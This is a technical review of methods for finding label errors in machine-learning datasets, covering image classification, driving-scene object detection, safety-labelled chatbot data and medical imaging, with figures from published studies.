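A model can also learn labelling mistakes, because human errors follow patterns in the input. Chong and colleagues raised the rate of label errors in steps to 20% and measured accuracy against both faulty and clean test labels. With the more realistic kinds of human error, accuracy appeared to rise on the faulty test labels but fell steadily on the clean ones. With uniform noise, accuracy on the clean labels stayed high.

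Their best general method averages the predictions of three language models and ranks examples by loss. The next table shows the share of errors it missed. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first supports or contradicts the second.

| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | Error rate | Missed when the budget equals the error rate | Missed with twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
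| TweetNLP | Individual workers | 5% | 34% | 12% |
| SNLI | Individual workers | 5% | 54% | 32% |
| TweetNLP | Majority vote of workers | 20% | 52% | 35% |

In the last row, reviewers would recheck about 41% of the dataset and still miss more than a third of the errors. Most of the crowd had made these same mistakes, so the model learned them as a consistent pattern.

Better models help more with scattered mistakes than with shared ones. Across 13 language models, those with a lower loss on the task were better at finding errors. In TweetNLP, the language models found 66% of the individual workers' errors, compared with 31% for an older and much simpler network. They found 48% of the majority-vote errors, compared with 44% for the simpler network. These language models date from 2022 or earlier, so current ones would probably find more of the scattered errors, but the small gain on majority-vote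 errors gives less reason to expect progress there.

Human errors are not always the hardest to detect. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, also planted errors based on a model's confusions. They trained a network on clean labels, then gave each selected image the wrong class to which the network assigned the highest probability. The table shows F1 scores for two checks that use CLIP's features: the neighbour check SimiFeat, and SEMD, which fits a simple classifier to the features and applies confident learning.

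| Dataset and errors | Error rate | SEMD | SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 60% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, model's confusions | 10% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 17% | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform noise | 60% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, model's confusions | 10% | 58.0% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 40% | 73.9% | 77.0% |

Human errors were easier to find than the model's confusions in three of the four comparisons, but they were also more common, which tends to raise F1. Uniform noise was the easiest to find in every column.

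Srikanth and colleagues suggest that SEMD did relatively poorly on human errors because its predictions resembled the annotator's. A check cannot find a mistake that its own model also makes. The highest F1 on the human errors in CIFAR-100, 77.9%, came from using CLIP to compare each image with the class names. This method cannot learn the annotators' mistakes, though it can still confuse classes.

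### Other kinds of difficulty

Reviewers also have to divide their attention between label errors, outliers and atypical examples. Seedat and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty, including several types of mislabelling, noisy or unrelated images, and valid images with an unusual position or zoom. They introduced each kind into clean data in varying proportions. They also varied the datasets, networks and random starting points, for a total of more than 14,000 setups. Most used MNIST or CIFAR-10, with some additional tests on tabular data.

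Uniform label errors and unrelated images, such as photographs among handwritten digits, were much easier to find than instance-dependent label errors and atypical examples. The instance-dependent errors were fairly simple. In the examples Seedat and colleagues give, a handwritten 1 is labelled as a 7 and a car as a truck, so the mistake depends more on the class than on the image. Annotators' mistakes on blurred or unusual images could be even harder to find.

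Methods that track the model's confidence during training, such as dataset cartography and area under the margin, worked best overall. Differences between methods of the same type were mostly too small to be statistically significant, so choosing a suitable type matters more for a developer than choosing its newest version. Some other methods, including those based on gradients, ranked the examples quite differently when the researchers repeated the training, so chance partly determines which errors reviewers never see.

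Most methods became much less accurate as the share of difficult examples grew. Seedat and colleagues advise using them only when that share is low, because near 50% the difficult examples no longer differ clearly from the rest.

Pickler and colleagues did not find this decline with uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the averaged margin missed 7.2% of errors at a 20% error rate and 5.7% at 50%. Their budget grew with the error rate, which makes the task easier. Even at the 50% rate, the correct label was also still the most common in each class, with a 50% share compared with about 5.6% for each wrong label. Errors that follow a model's confusions are less evenly spread. When Srikanth and colleagues raised the rate of these errors to 60%, SEMD did far worse than the comparison with class names. To judge whether a check will work, a developer therefore needs to know whether the correct label is still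 the most common one for each kind of input, as well as the overall error rate.

None of these methods shows what is wrong with an example, because each reduces the example to a single number. Suppose a trial model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1 for the crossing woman labelled "no person", the parking receipt and the man in the wheelchair. The loss is 2.3 for all three, although only the woman's label is wrong. The researchers could score the methods on the benchmark because they knew which difficulty they had planted. In a real dataset, a method that is good at finding every kind of difficulty will put all of them near the top of the same list. Atypical examples then take up some of the places that reviewers have time to check, and some label errors fall below the cut-off.

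### What people found when they rechecked real labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets and asked crowd workers to check the flagged labels. Five workers judged each example, choosing the recorded label, the class the model suggested, both or neither. The recorded label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it alone.

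| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Wrong | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 221 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 1,650 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 | 1,902 | 19% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 2,524 | 54% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 630 | 75% |
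| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 11 | 88% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 585 | 55% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 | 268 | 73% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 32 | 90% |

Precision averaged 51% across the ten datasets. In total, the workers considered 7,908 of the 15,620 labels correct. Some of these false alarms were valid but unusual examples, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

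The workers' verdicts were unreliable. Chong and colleagues noticed that some workers had answered implausibly fast, so they repeated the check on the IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews with stricter controls. Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for IMDB and from 0.01 to 0.56 for Amazon. The number of confirmed errors fell from 725 to 541 for IMDB and from 732 to 510 for Amazon. For Amazon, the new workers reversed 43% of the earlier verdicts. Confident learning's corrected precision was 41% on IMDB and 51% on Amazon.

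Rechecking only flagged labels measures precision, but not how many wrong labels were missed. Northcutt and colleagues therefore had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, with flagged and unflagged images from each class. The experts spent about 67 seconds on each image, while the crowd workers spent five. The experts judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones to be wrong.

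The lower rate among unflagged images applies to a much larger group. Confident learning had flagged about 11% of the 50,000 images:

errors found = 10.9% × 41.4% = 4.5% of the dataset

errors missed = 89.1% × 16.0% = 14.3% of the dataset

By this estimate, the check missed about three quarters of the errors, partly because it flagged too few images. If almost 19% of the labels were wrong, a check that flagged only 11% of the images would have missed about 42% of the errors even if every flag had been correct.

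The result also depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged cases, the experts thought both the recorded label and the model's suggestion applied, for example because the picture showed two objects. A stricter count includes only images where they preferred the model's suggestion to the recorded label. These made up 17.7% of the flagged images and 3.2% of the unflagged ones. The same calculation then gives a false negative rate of about 60%. The sample had equal numbers from every class, so both figures are rough.

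### Labels for training harmless language models

Developers of chatbots and content filters use labelled comments and conversations to teach models what is harmful. If a dangerous reply is labelled "safe", a chatbot may learn to produce it or a filter may learn to let it through. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in 11 datasets from five sources. They used the ranking version of SimiFeat with features from a language model.

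| Source | Content | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Online comments, with seven separate labels | 2.2% to 5.7% |
| BeaverTails | Single questions and chatbot replies | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | Single questions and chatbot replies | 4.5% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | Attempts to provoke harmful replies | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Pairs of conversations | 15.1% |

The average was 6.16%. Zhu and colleagues describe the flagged labels as errors that they found and fixed, but people checked only a small sample, so the figures show how many labels were flagged rather than how many were wrong.

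The two highest rates also reflect how the researchers converted the data, so they don't measure how often Anthropic's annotators made mistakes. In Anthropic's Harmless set, annotators had chosen the less harmful of two conversations. The researchers split each pair and labelled the chosen one harmless and the other harmful, even though both might be harmful. They acknowledge that this caused most of the noise. For the Red-Team set, they cut long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so an innocent opening question could be labelled harmful.

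The most useful evidence comes from a recheck of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. In-house annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and found 415 wrong labels among the flagged comments and 189 among the unflagged ones. The paper concludes that the check detects 68.7% of the errors that people can find (415 of 604).

That figure applies only to a sample in which half of the comments are flagged. In the full dataset, the check flagged just 4.82%:

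errors found = 4.82% × 41.5% = 2.0% of the dataset

errors missed = 95.18% × 18.9% = 18.0% of the dataset

The check therefore missed about 90% of the errors. In a dataset of two million comments, it would find roughly 40,000 wrong labels and leave 360,000. Again, a large part of the problem was that the check flagged too few labels. Even if every flag had been correct, it would have missed about 76% of the errors. The flags were useful for deciding which labels to review first, because a flagged label was 2.2 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, compared with 2.6 times in ImageNet.

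Many of the 604 "errors" may be differences of opinion. The dataset records what share of annotators called each comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3, so a comment could count as toxic even if most of its annotators did not call it toxic. An in-house annotator who called such a comment harmless might have agreed with the majority. These counts don't show whether the false negative rate for clear mistakes is higher or lower than 90%.

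The paper also estimates that the check saves about 90% of the human effort needed to find toxic comments labelled as non-toxic. Reviewers would find as many by reading 4.35% of the dataset with the check as by reading 47% at random. This estimate assumes that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled non-toxic. If the true share were 6%, reviewers reading at random would find them twice as fast, and the saving would fall to about 82%.

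In a later audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset by hand and with automated tools, and ran experiments on how it affects model safety. They found quality problems and failures in how harmlessness is conceptualized in the dataset, and showed that these can make models behave less consistently across demographic groups. A search for wrong labels might miss a poor definition of harm, because annotators can apply it correctly and consistently.

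## How are missing and misplaced labels found in driving images?

Ranking existing labels cannot reveal an object that nobody labelled. Each crop in the pedestrian dataset comes from a box that someone drew around part of a street scene. If the annotator overlooked a child between two parked cars, the dataset has no crop, label or detection score for that child. Sieberichs and colleagues treated each KITTI box as a separate image, so their checks could find boxes with the wrong class but not people who had no box.

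Driving systems usually have to locate people as well as classify them. An object detector takes a whole image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, which is the model's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of that class. The training labels are also boxes with classes. Anything outside the labelled boxes normally counts as background, so if a child was left unlabelled, the training loss penalises the detector for finding that child.

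### Missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes

To compare two boxes, researchers calculate their intersection over union, here called overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes have an overlap of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an overlap of 0. In their 2026 re-annotation of four datasets, Penquitt and colleagues paired new, more careful boxes with the original ones wherever the overlap was at least 0.5. They then defined three kinds of error:

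- A missing box is a new box that has no partner and overlaps every original box by 0.1 or less.
- A misaligned box also has no partner, but overlaps an original box by between 0.1 and 0.5.
- A wrong class is a pair of boxes that overlap by more than 0.7 but have different classes.

The same placement error reduces overlap more for a small object. Suppose an annotator places a box four pixels too far to the left. For a nearby pedestrian 40 pixels wide, the overlap with the correct box is still 0.82. For a distant one 8 pixels wide, it is 0.33, so the box counts as misaligned. In a crowd, a missing label may also be counted as misaligned, because an unlabelled person standing partly behind a labelled one may overlap that person's box by more than 0.1.

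### Letting a detector propose errors

A developer can run a trial detector on the images and look for unmatched predictions, which are predicted boxes that do not overlap any labelled box of the same class by at least 0.5. Some are the detector's mistakes, and others are objects that the annotators missed or boxed badly. In the simplest check, a reviewer examines the unmatched predictions with the highest confidence scores. Several specialised methods are designed to rank the predictions better.

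*ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) compares labels with out-of-sample predictions and scores each kind of error separately. A labelled box looks badly located if it fits poorly with the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class. Its class looks wrong if the model predicts a very similar box of another class with confidence above 0.95. To find overlooked objects, ObjectLab scores the predictions instead of the labels, again using only those above 0.95. This threshold keeps the list of suspected omissions short, but few predictions of distant pedestrians are likely to reach it.

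ObjectLab then combines the box scores into one score per image, using an average that gives more weight to low scores. A low score means the image's labels are suspect. Two good boxes at 0.9 and one bad one at 0.1 produce 0.48, well below the plain average of 0.63. With the same scores, a busy street with 20 good boxes and one bad one gets 0.82, close to the 0.90 it would get without the bad box.

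Loss inspection uses the detector's training loss and requires a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that might contain an object, and the second classifies each region and adjusts its box. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) add up the classification and box-position losses of both stages for each prediction. If the first stage gives a high probability that a region contains an object but the labels show only background, its classification loss is high, which suggests a missing box. A wrong class label raises the second stage's classification loss, and a shifted box raises the box-position losses.

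One study simulated four kinds of label error in daytime driving images and in photographs with letters pasted into them. It removed boxes, shifted them, gave them the wrong class, and added boxes where there was no object. Loss inspection was the only one of five methods that found all four kinds efficiently. For real errors, the study measured only precision, by reviewing 200 proposals per dataset. Precision was up to 71.5% on public datasets and 97% on a company's images of car parts.

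The third method addresses detectors' tendency to be overconfident, even about badly placed boxes. In *MetaDetect*, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) trained a second model to estimate, from measurements of each prediction, whether the predicted box is correct. A prediction that matches no label but that the second model rates as probably correct may reveal a label error. But the second model learns which boxes are correct from the original labels. When the detector finds a pedestrian the annotators missed, that prediction is marked as a false detection in the second model's training data. If annotators regularly skipped distant people, the second model may learn to rate small boxes as probably wrong.

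### Following an object through time

A single image gives little evidence about a blurred shape, but a recording shows whether the shape moves like a person or a vehicle. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system built on this idea. The work used lidar, which measures distances with pulses of light, and three-dimensional bounding boxes.

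Fixy links overlapping boxes from different sources, such as human labels, predictions and other sensors, at the same moment. It then links boxes from one moment to the next to form a track for each object. From existing labels, it learns how common different volumes and speeds are for each class. These learned distributions, together with the user's choice of what to look for, are the "learned observation assertions" of the title. Fixy scores each track by the average logarithm of its likelihoods.

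In one of the paper's examples, a detector finds an unlabelled truck at two successive moments. The volumes measured at those moments have likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39, and the truck's speed has a likelihood of 0.21, so the score is (log 0.37 + log 0.39 + log 0.21) / 3, or −1.17. To find missed objects, Fixy discards every track that contains a human label and ranks the rest from most to least plausible. A box that changes size from moment to moment is probably a false detection, so it gets a lower score.

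The researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labelling company had never labelled. Fixy ranked 18 of them among its top ten candidates per class, a false negative rate of 25%. In a public dataset from Lyft, they found errors in 32 of 46 scenes, and Fixy's top ten candidates included at least one error in each of the 32. On average, 69% of those candidates were real errors, compared with 39% for a hand-written consistency rule whose candidates were sorted by confidence.

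Fixy found a motorcycle that the labelling company and an internal audit had both missed. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles. But Fixy ignored tracks with only one or two boxes, so it could still miss a pedestrian who appears even more briefly. It may also rank unusual road users low. If the existing labels contain few wheelchair users, for example, their volume and speed will look implausible for a pedestrian.

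### Training on errors made on purpose

These methods all use a fixed rule to decide which disagreements between labels and predictions look like errors. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues trained a network to make that decision. They altered about 20% of the labels in a dataset by deleting some, changing the class of others and adding labels for objects that weren't there. The network received the image, a map of the altered labels, a map of an ordinary model's predictions and, for most datasets, a map of the differences between the two. It learned to mark where the labels had been altered.

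On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which annotators outlined each object, the network found 95.8% of the planted errors with a precision of 40.2%. It found 70.4% of the real errors with a precision of 6.6%, so a reviewer would check about 15 proposals for each error found. The 70.4% is probably too high, because all 459 errors on the reference list came from proposals by an older method or by this network, and the list therefore leaves out any errors that both missed.

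The network did slightly better on planted errors when given only the three maps, without the camera image. It seems to have learned mainly which disagreements between labels and predictions matter. If the labels and the ordinary model both miss a pedestrian, the maps contain no disagreement to learn from. The planted errors in Cityscapes also covered at least 800 pixels each (20 by 40, for example), so the network wasn't trained on very small objects.

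### Annotating four datasets again

Measuring how many missing boxes a check overlooks requires people to search whole images. In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published new annotations for KITTI, Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They paid for 5,000 hours of annotation, which they organised in stages:

1. For each image and class, three annotators marked every possible object with a point. Each could add to the earlier marks, and the instructions told them to include objects they were unsure about.
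2. Two annotators drew or corrected a box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 annotators chose a class for each box, which produced a soft label.
4. Further annotators answered for ambiguous objects, experts merged duplicate boxes, and the team adjusted the soft labels for people's tendency to accept a suggested class.

For the Cityscapes training images, annotators only added objects to the original labels. The other images in the project went through the whole process.

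The error columns in the next table give the number of errors as a percentage of the original annotations. The main count includes objects of any size whose most likely class has a probability of at least 0.5. The stricter count requires a probability of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels.

| Dataset | Change in number of objects | Missing | Misaligned | Wrong class | Missing (stricter) | Misaligned (stricter) |
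|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Pascal VOC | +8.6% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| COCO | +40.0% | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| KITTI | +60.0% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |

Wrong classes, which most checks in earlier sections look for, were the rarest kind of error in every dataset. Penquitt and colleagues call missing boxes the main source of error in all four datasets, which is true of the main count, but misaligned boxes were more common in three of them under the stricter criterion.

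Not every new box corrects a mistake. COCO's original annotators could draw one large box around a crowd, while the new annotators boxed each person. KITTI has "don't care" regions, where the original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled, and the new annotators labelled everything in them. The number of missing boxes in KITTI therefore depends heavily on which objects count:

| KITTI objects included | Missing boxes | Share of original annotations |
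|---|---|---|
| All objects | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Only those outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Only those at least 40 pixels tall | 1,179 | 3.0% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, class probability at least 0.8 | 961 | 2.4% |
| The same, outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 1.0% |

Object size explains most of the fall from 57.4% to 2.4%, since about 95% of the missing objects were less than 40 pixels tall. The 2.4% still includes objects inside "don't care" regions.

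The new annotations are incomplete too. Experts who searched 600 KITTI images found that the original labels left out 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones left out 11.6%. Of 849 KITTI boxes that appeared only in the original labels, experts accepted 594 as real objects that belonged in the dataset, so the new annotators had missed these.

### How many real errors the detectors found

Penquitt and colleagues used the new annotations as the reference to compare the three specialised methods with simply ranking unmatched predictions by confidence. The predictions came from Grounding DINO, which detects whatever classes a user names in text. Loss inspection required a different detector, Cascade R-CNN. A proposal counted as correct if its overlap with a real error was at least 0.1, which is enough to direct a reviewer to the right place.

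The table gives each method's results at the threshold with its highest F1, for all errors in the main count.

| Dataset | Errors found by confidence ranking | Precision of confidence ranking | F1, confidence ranking | F1, ObjectLab | F1, MetaDetect | F1, loss inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 43.8% | 28.1% | 34.2% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 26.0% |
| COCO | 51.1% | 37.9% | 43.5% | 30.8% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
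| KITTI | 62.3% | 56.6% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| Pascal VOC | 54.3% | 37.1% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 36.1% | 9.6% |

Confidence ranking had the highest F1 on all four datasets, but still missed 38% to 56% of the errors. These figures use the thresholds that maximise F1, which a developer could not find without already knowing the errors.

F1 also weights precision and the share of errors found equally, which suits few safety-critical projects. A developer who worries more about missed pedestrians can review more of the list. Reviewing every unmatched prediction found more than 98% of the errors in each dataset, but with a precision between 0.4% and 2.1%. Reviewers would look at about 48 boxes per error on COCO and about 256 on Pascal VOC. The high share of errors found is partly due to the generous matching rule. Grounding DINO kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.01, and with so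 many boxes in each image, some probably overlapped an error by chance.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than the table suggests. Under the stricter criterion, MetaDetect had the highest F1 on three datasets, although its lead was large only on KITTI (40.7% against 28.8% for confidence ranking). This would fit the concern that MetaDetect learns to score small boxes low, since the stricter criterion excludes them. ObjectLab scores whole images, so Penquitt and colleagues also had to adapt it by multiplying its image score by each prediction's confidence.

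The choice of detector mattered at least as much. With Cascade R-CNN, reviewing every unmatched prediction found only 57% to 79% of the errors, so the rest would have been missed however the predictions were ranked. A developer should therefore check whether the detector proposes boxes for the objects that matter before comparing ways to rank them.

### Small and distant pedestrians

The 40-pixel limit removes many people whom a car needs to detect. A pedestrian's height in the image is roughly

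height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 31 metres. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 57 metres to stop if it starts braking at 7 m/s² after one second. A person 57 metres away appears about 21 pixels tall. The stricter criterion is useful for counting obvious mistakes, but developers should not treat the smaller objects as unimportant.

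KITTI's original labels missed some pedestrians who were neither small nor doubtful. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels and found 228 overlooked people at least 25 pixels tall outside the "don't care" regions. Of these, 42 were at least 40 pixels tall and had a probability of at least 0.8 of being a pedestrian.

That study also measured how many errors the detectors could have revealed. It counted 330 missing or misaligned boxes for pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, including those in "don't care" regions. YOLOX's predictions covered 186 of them, leaving 44% with no prediction for a reviewer to check. Cascade R-CNN's predictions covered 260, leaving 21%. Without the height limit, up to 66% of errors went unnoticed.

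A detector trained on the faulty labels may be especially poor at finding the objects those labels omit. In the 2026 work, RT-DETR trained on KITTI's original labels had an average precision of 78.5% against those labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which the researchers had not trained on KITTI, scored 29.2% against the original labels and 39.4% against the new ones. Training RT-DETR on the new labels raised its average precision against them by 34 percentage points, so the architecture was not the main obstacle. RT-DETR had learned from the original labels to miss small objects, whether the annotators had left them unlabelled by policy or by mistake.

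This favours a detector trained on other data, but even Grounding DINO produced too few small boxes when the researchers kept only predictions with a confidence above 0.2. At a threshold of 0.01, its predictions covered nearly all the errors in KITTI. Many distant pedestrians are therefore probably on its list, but so far down that a reviewer who can check only part of the list never reaches them. Reviewing small boxes as a separate list would prevent larger objects from ranking above them, though the reviewer would still face many false alarms.

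Comparing video frames can also reveal missing labels. At 80 km/h, a car that is 57 metres from a standing pedestrian is only 35 metres away one second later, and the person's size in the image has grown from 21 to 35 pixels. If an annotator labels the person only in the later frame, a system that links boxes over time can look for the missing label in the earlier one. Kang and colleagues tested this kind of search with Fixy. They found only one such gap in their data, a car with a missing box, and Fixy ranked it first.

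## Which harmful examples look normal to the checks?

Every check described so far looks for a mismatch, either between a label and other evidence or between an input and the rest of the data. Some harmful training examples have no such mismatch. They get ordinary detection scores, so reviewers who start with the most suspicious examples may never reach them, and a developer needs other evidence to find them.

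### Groups that share a wrong label

Suppose the task counts people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, but an early version of the guidelines led annotators to label everyone with a bicycle "cyclist". All 200 people pushing bicycles in the dataset have the wrong label. They look most like each other, so each one's nearest neighbours have the same wrong label. With four-part cross-validation, the trial model that predicts about 50 of these crops has trained on the other 150. If it gives a held-out crop a probability of 0.95 for "cyclist", the loss is 0.05, lower than for many correct labels. As with the ambiguous teenagers, no score calculated from the dataset can show whether these labels are wrong, because the dataset would look the same if the task counted these people as cyclists.

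Checks can miss much smaller groups too. On MNIST, Sieberichs and colleagues had ECS flag an image if more than 180 of its 200 nearest neighbours were close to it but had a different label. If 21 images with the same wrong label form a tight group, each has the other 20 among its 200 nearest neighbours. At most 180 neighbours can then have a different label, so ECS flags none of the 21 images, which make up 0.035% of the training set. ECS can flag every image in a group of 20, because up to 181 of each image's neighbours can have a different label.

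Checks that compare fewer neighbours can miss even smaller groups:

| Check | Neighbours compared | Smallest tight group sure to escape |
|---|---|---|
| ECS, as used on MNIST | 200 | 21 |
| SimiFeat, voting version | 10 | 7 |
| SelfClean | The nearest with the same label and the nearest with another | 2 |

If seven similar images share the same wrong label, each can have the other six among its ten nearest neighbours, which is enough to win SimiFeat's vote. SelfClean gives two near-identical images with the same wrong label a score that suggests they are correctly labelled, because each is closer to the other than to any correctly labelled image. Video easily produces such groups. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian who stays in view for just over two seconds appears in 21 frames, and a wrong label may carry over from one frame to the next. Removing near duplicates before checking the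 labels would help with video, but not with mislabelled images of 200 different people pushing bicycles, because those images are not near duplicates.

Human annotators do produce groups like these. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied a version of CIFAR-10N in which about 17% of the labels are human errors. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving a different random part of the examples under study out of each, and calculated a memorisation score for each label:

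memorisation = P(network predicts the label, example in training) − P(network predicts the label, example left out)

Suppose a network predicts an example's wrong label with probability 0.9 when trained on that example and 0.1 when not. It needs to train on the example to reproduce the label, so an out-of-sample prediction will expose the error. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the network predicts the wrong label even for an image it wasn't trained on, so the prediction and the label agree. Errors of this second type were visibly more common among the human labels than among artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. Some formed tight clusters inside the true class, such as a group of deer labelled "horse".

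Comparing an example's label with those of more distant neighbours can help. For one deer labelled "dog", Lim and colleagues found that the closest neighbours had the same wrong label, while the 100 nearest included enough correctly labelled deer to reveal the error. But distant neighbours are more likely to belong to another class, so including them produces more false alarms.

The largest documented case is RVL-CDIP, a standard test for document classifiers. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories that its creators never defined. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report that seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The errors followed patterns. In the "letter" category, 31% of the labels were wrong, and 84% of the mislabelled pages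 that the team could relabel were memos.

In the test set, 11.8% of the 40,000 pages had a wrong or doubtful label. Confident learning, applied with eleven models, found between 10.5% and 22.8% of these pages. It missed the rest partly because it flagged few pages. But if reviewers had rechecked as many pages as there were bad labels, starting with the most suspicious, they would still have missed at least 60% of the bad labels. The models had learned mistaken conventions from the training labels.

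RVL-CDIP contains 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", most of them placeholders for missing documents, and 375 of these are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each classified all 54 "image not available" pages in the test set as advertisements. Eleven of the 54 had a different label, so a check based on these predictions would question those 11 and accept the other 43, although none of the 54 belongs in any category.

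Label errors can also concentrate in a group without affecting all of it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Only 60% of the images showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". They suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A classifier trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease.

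Average accuracy over a whole class can hide most of the damage that label errors do to one subclass. In a longer version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) added random errors to 25% of the labels of a single subclass in CIFAR-100. When the subclass was mountains, accuracy on the broader class fell from 87% to 82%, but accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

A guideline review can expose these errors because it starts from the task's definition instead of the labels. Reviewers list the kinds of input that matter, such as people pushing bicycles, and check what the guidelines say about each. They then look at a few examples of each kind, regardless of detection score. Ten random crops of people pushing bicycles would reveal the "cyclist" mistake, because all ten would be mislabelled. Larson and Leach began with 1,000 training pages from each category. They found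 bank cheques in both "budget" (8.8% of the pages reviewed) and "invoice" (3.8%), because nobody had decided where cheques belonged.

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend turning each safety concern into requirements that a project clearly either meets or fails. For example, a project could require two independent experts to approve the labelling rule for every listed type of road user.

Label errors found where a model disagrees with the labels can suggest which groups of examples to review. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, experts rechecked photographs of the retina on which a model and the human graders had disagreed. Graders had labelled some eyes as needing referral for diabetic eye disease when they had none. Of these images, 28.5% showed highly short-sighted eyes and 10% showed age-related macular degeneration. A developer with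 these results could recheck all the highly short-sighted eyes, including those on which the model agreed with the label.

Subgroup tests, which measure accuracy separately for each kind of input, work only if the test labels are trustworthy. If the people who labelled the test set followed the same faulty guidelines as those who labelled the training set, a classifier that labels everyone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist will get a perfect score on that subgroup.

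### Correct labels with misleading cues

A classifier can learn the wrong pattern from a dataset even if every label is right. Suppose a set of chest X-rays comes in equal numbers from two hospitals, each of which prints its own marker in the corner of the image. Pneumonia is present in 60% of the images from hospital A, which treats severe cases, and in 5% of those from hospital B. A classifier that predicts pneumonia for every image with A's marker and no pneumonia for every image with B's will be right on 77.5% of the images, the average of 60% and 95%, but it will fail at a third hospital with a different marker.

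There are no label errors here for the checks to find. If the trial model relies on the marker, the pneumonia cases from hospital A get a low loss and look normal. The labels that look most suspicious are those of pneumonia patients at B and patients without pneumonia at A. Those labels are correct, and those patients' images are the ones that could teach the model to look at the lungs.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a real case in ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a classifier trained on it and noticed that when the classifier missed a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), the patient often had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It was worse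 at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal, than treated ones, which are usually harmless.

In RVL-CDIP, the cue is a reference number that lawyers stamped on the pages. About 92% of pages have one, and documents with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category. On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the numbers start with a 5. Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on the position, format and content of these stamps, and it chose the right category out of 16 for 69% of the pages, compared with about 6% for guessing. When they erased the stamps from the test pages, a leading model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

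These experiments suggest that developers can test a suspected cue by training a model on the cue alone, and by removing the cue from the test images and checking whether accuracy falls. They may find cues to test in provenance records, which document where each example came from and how it reached the dataset. For example, the original file names in RVL-CDIP contain the stamped numbers, and a classifier that used only the file names was almost as accurate as the one that used the stamps.

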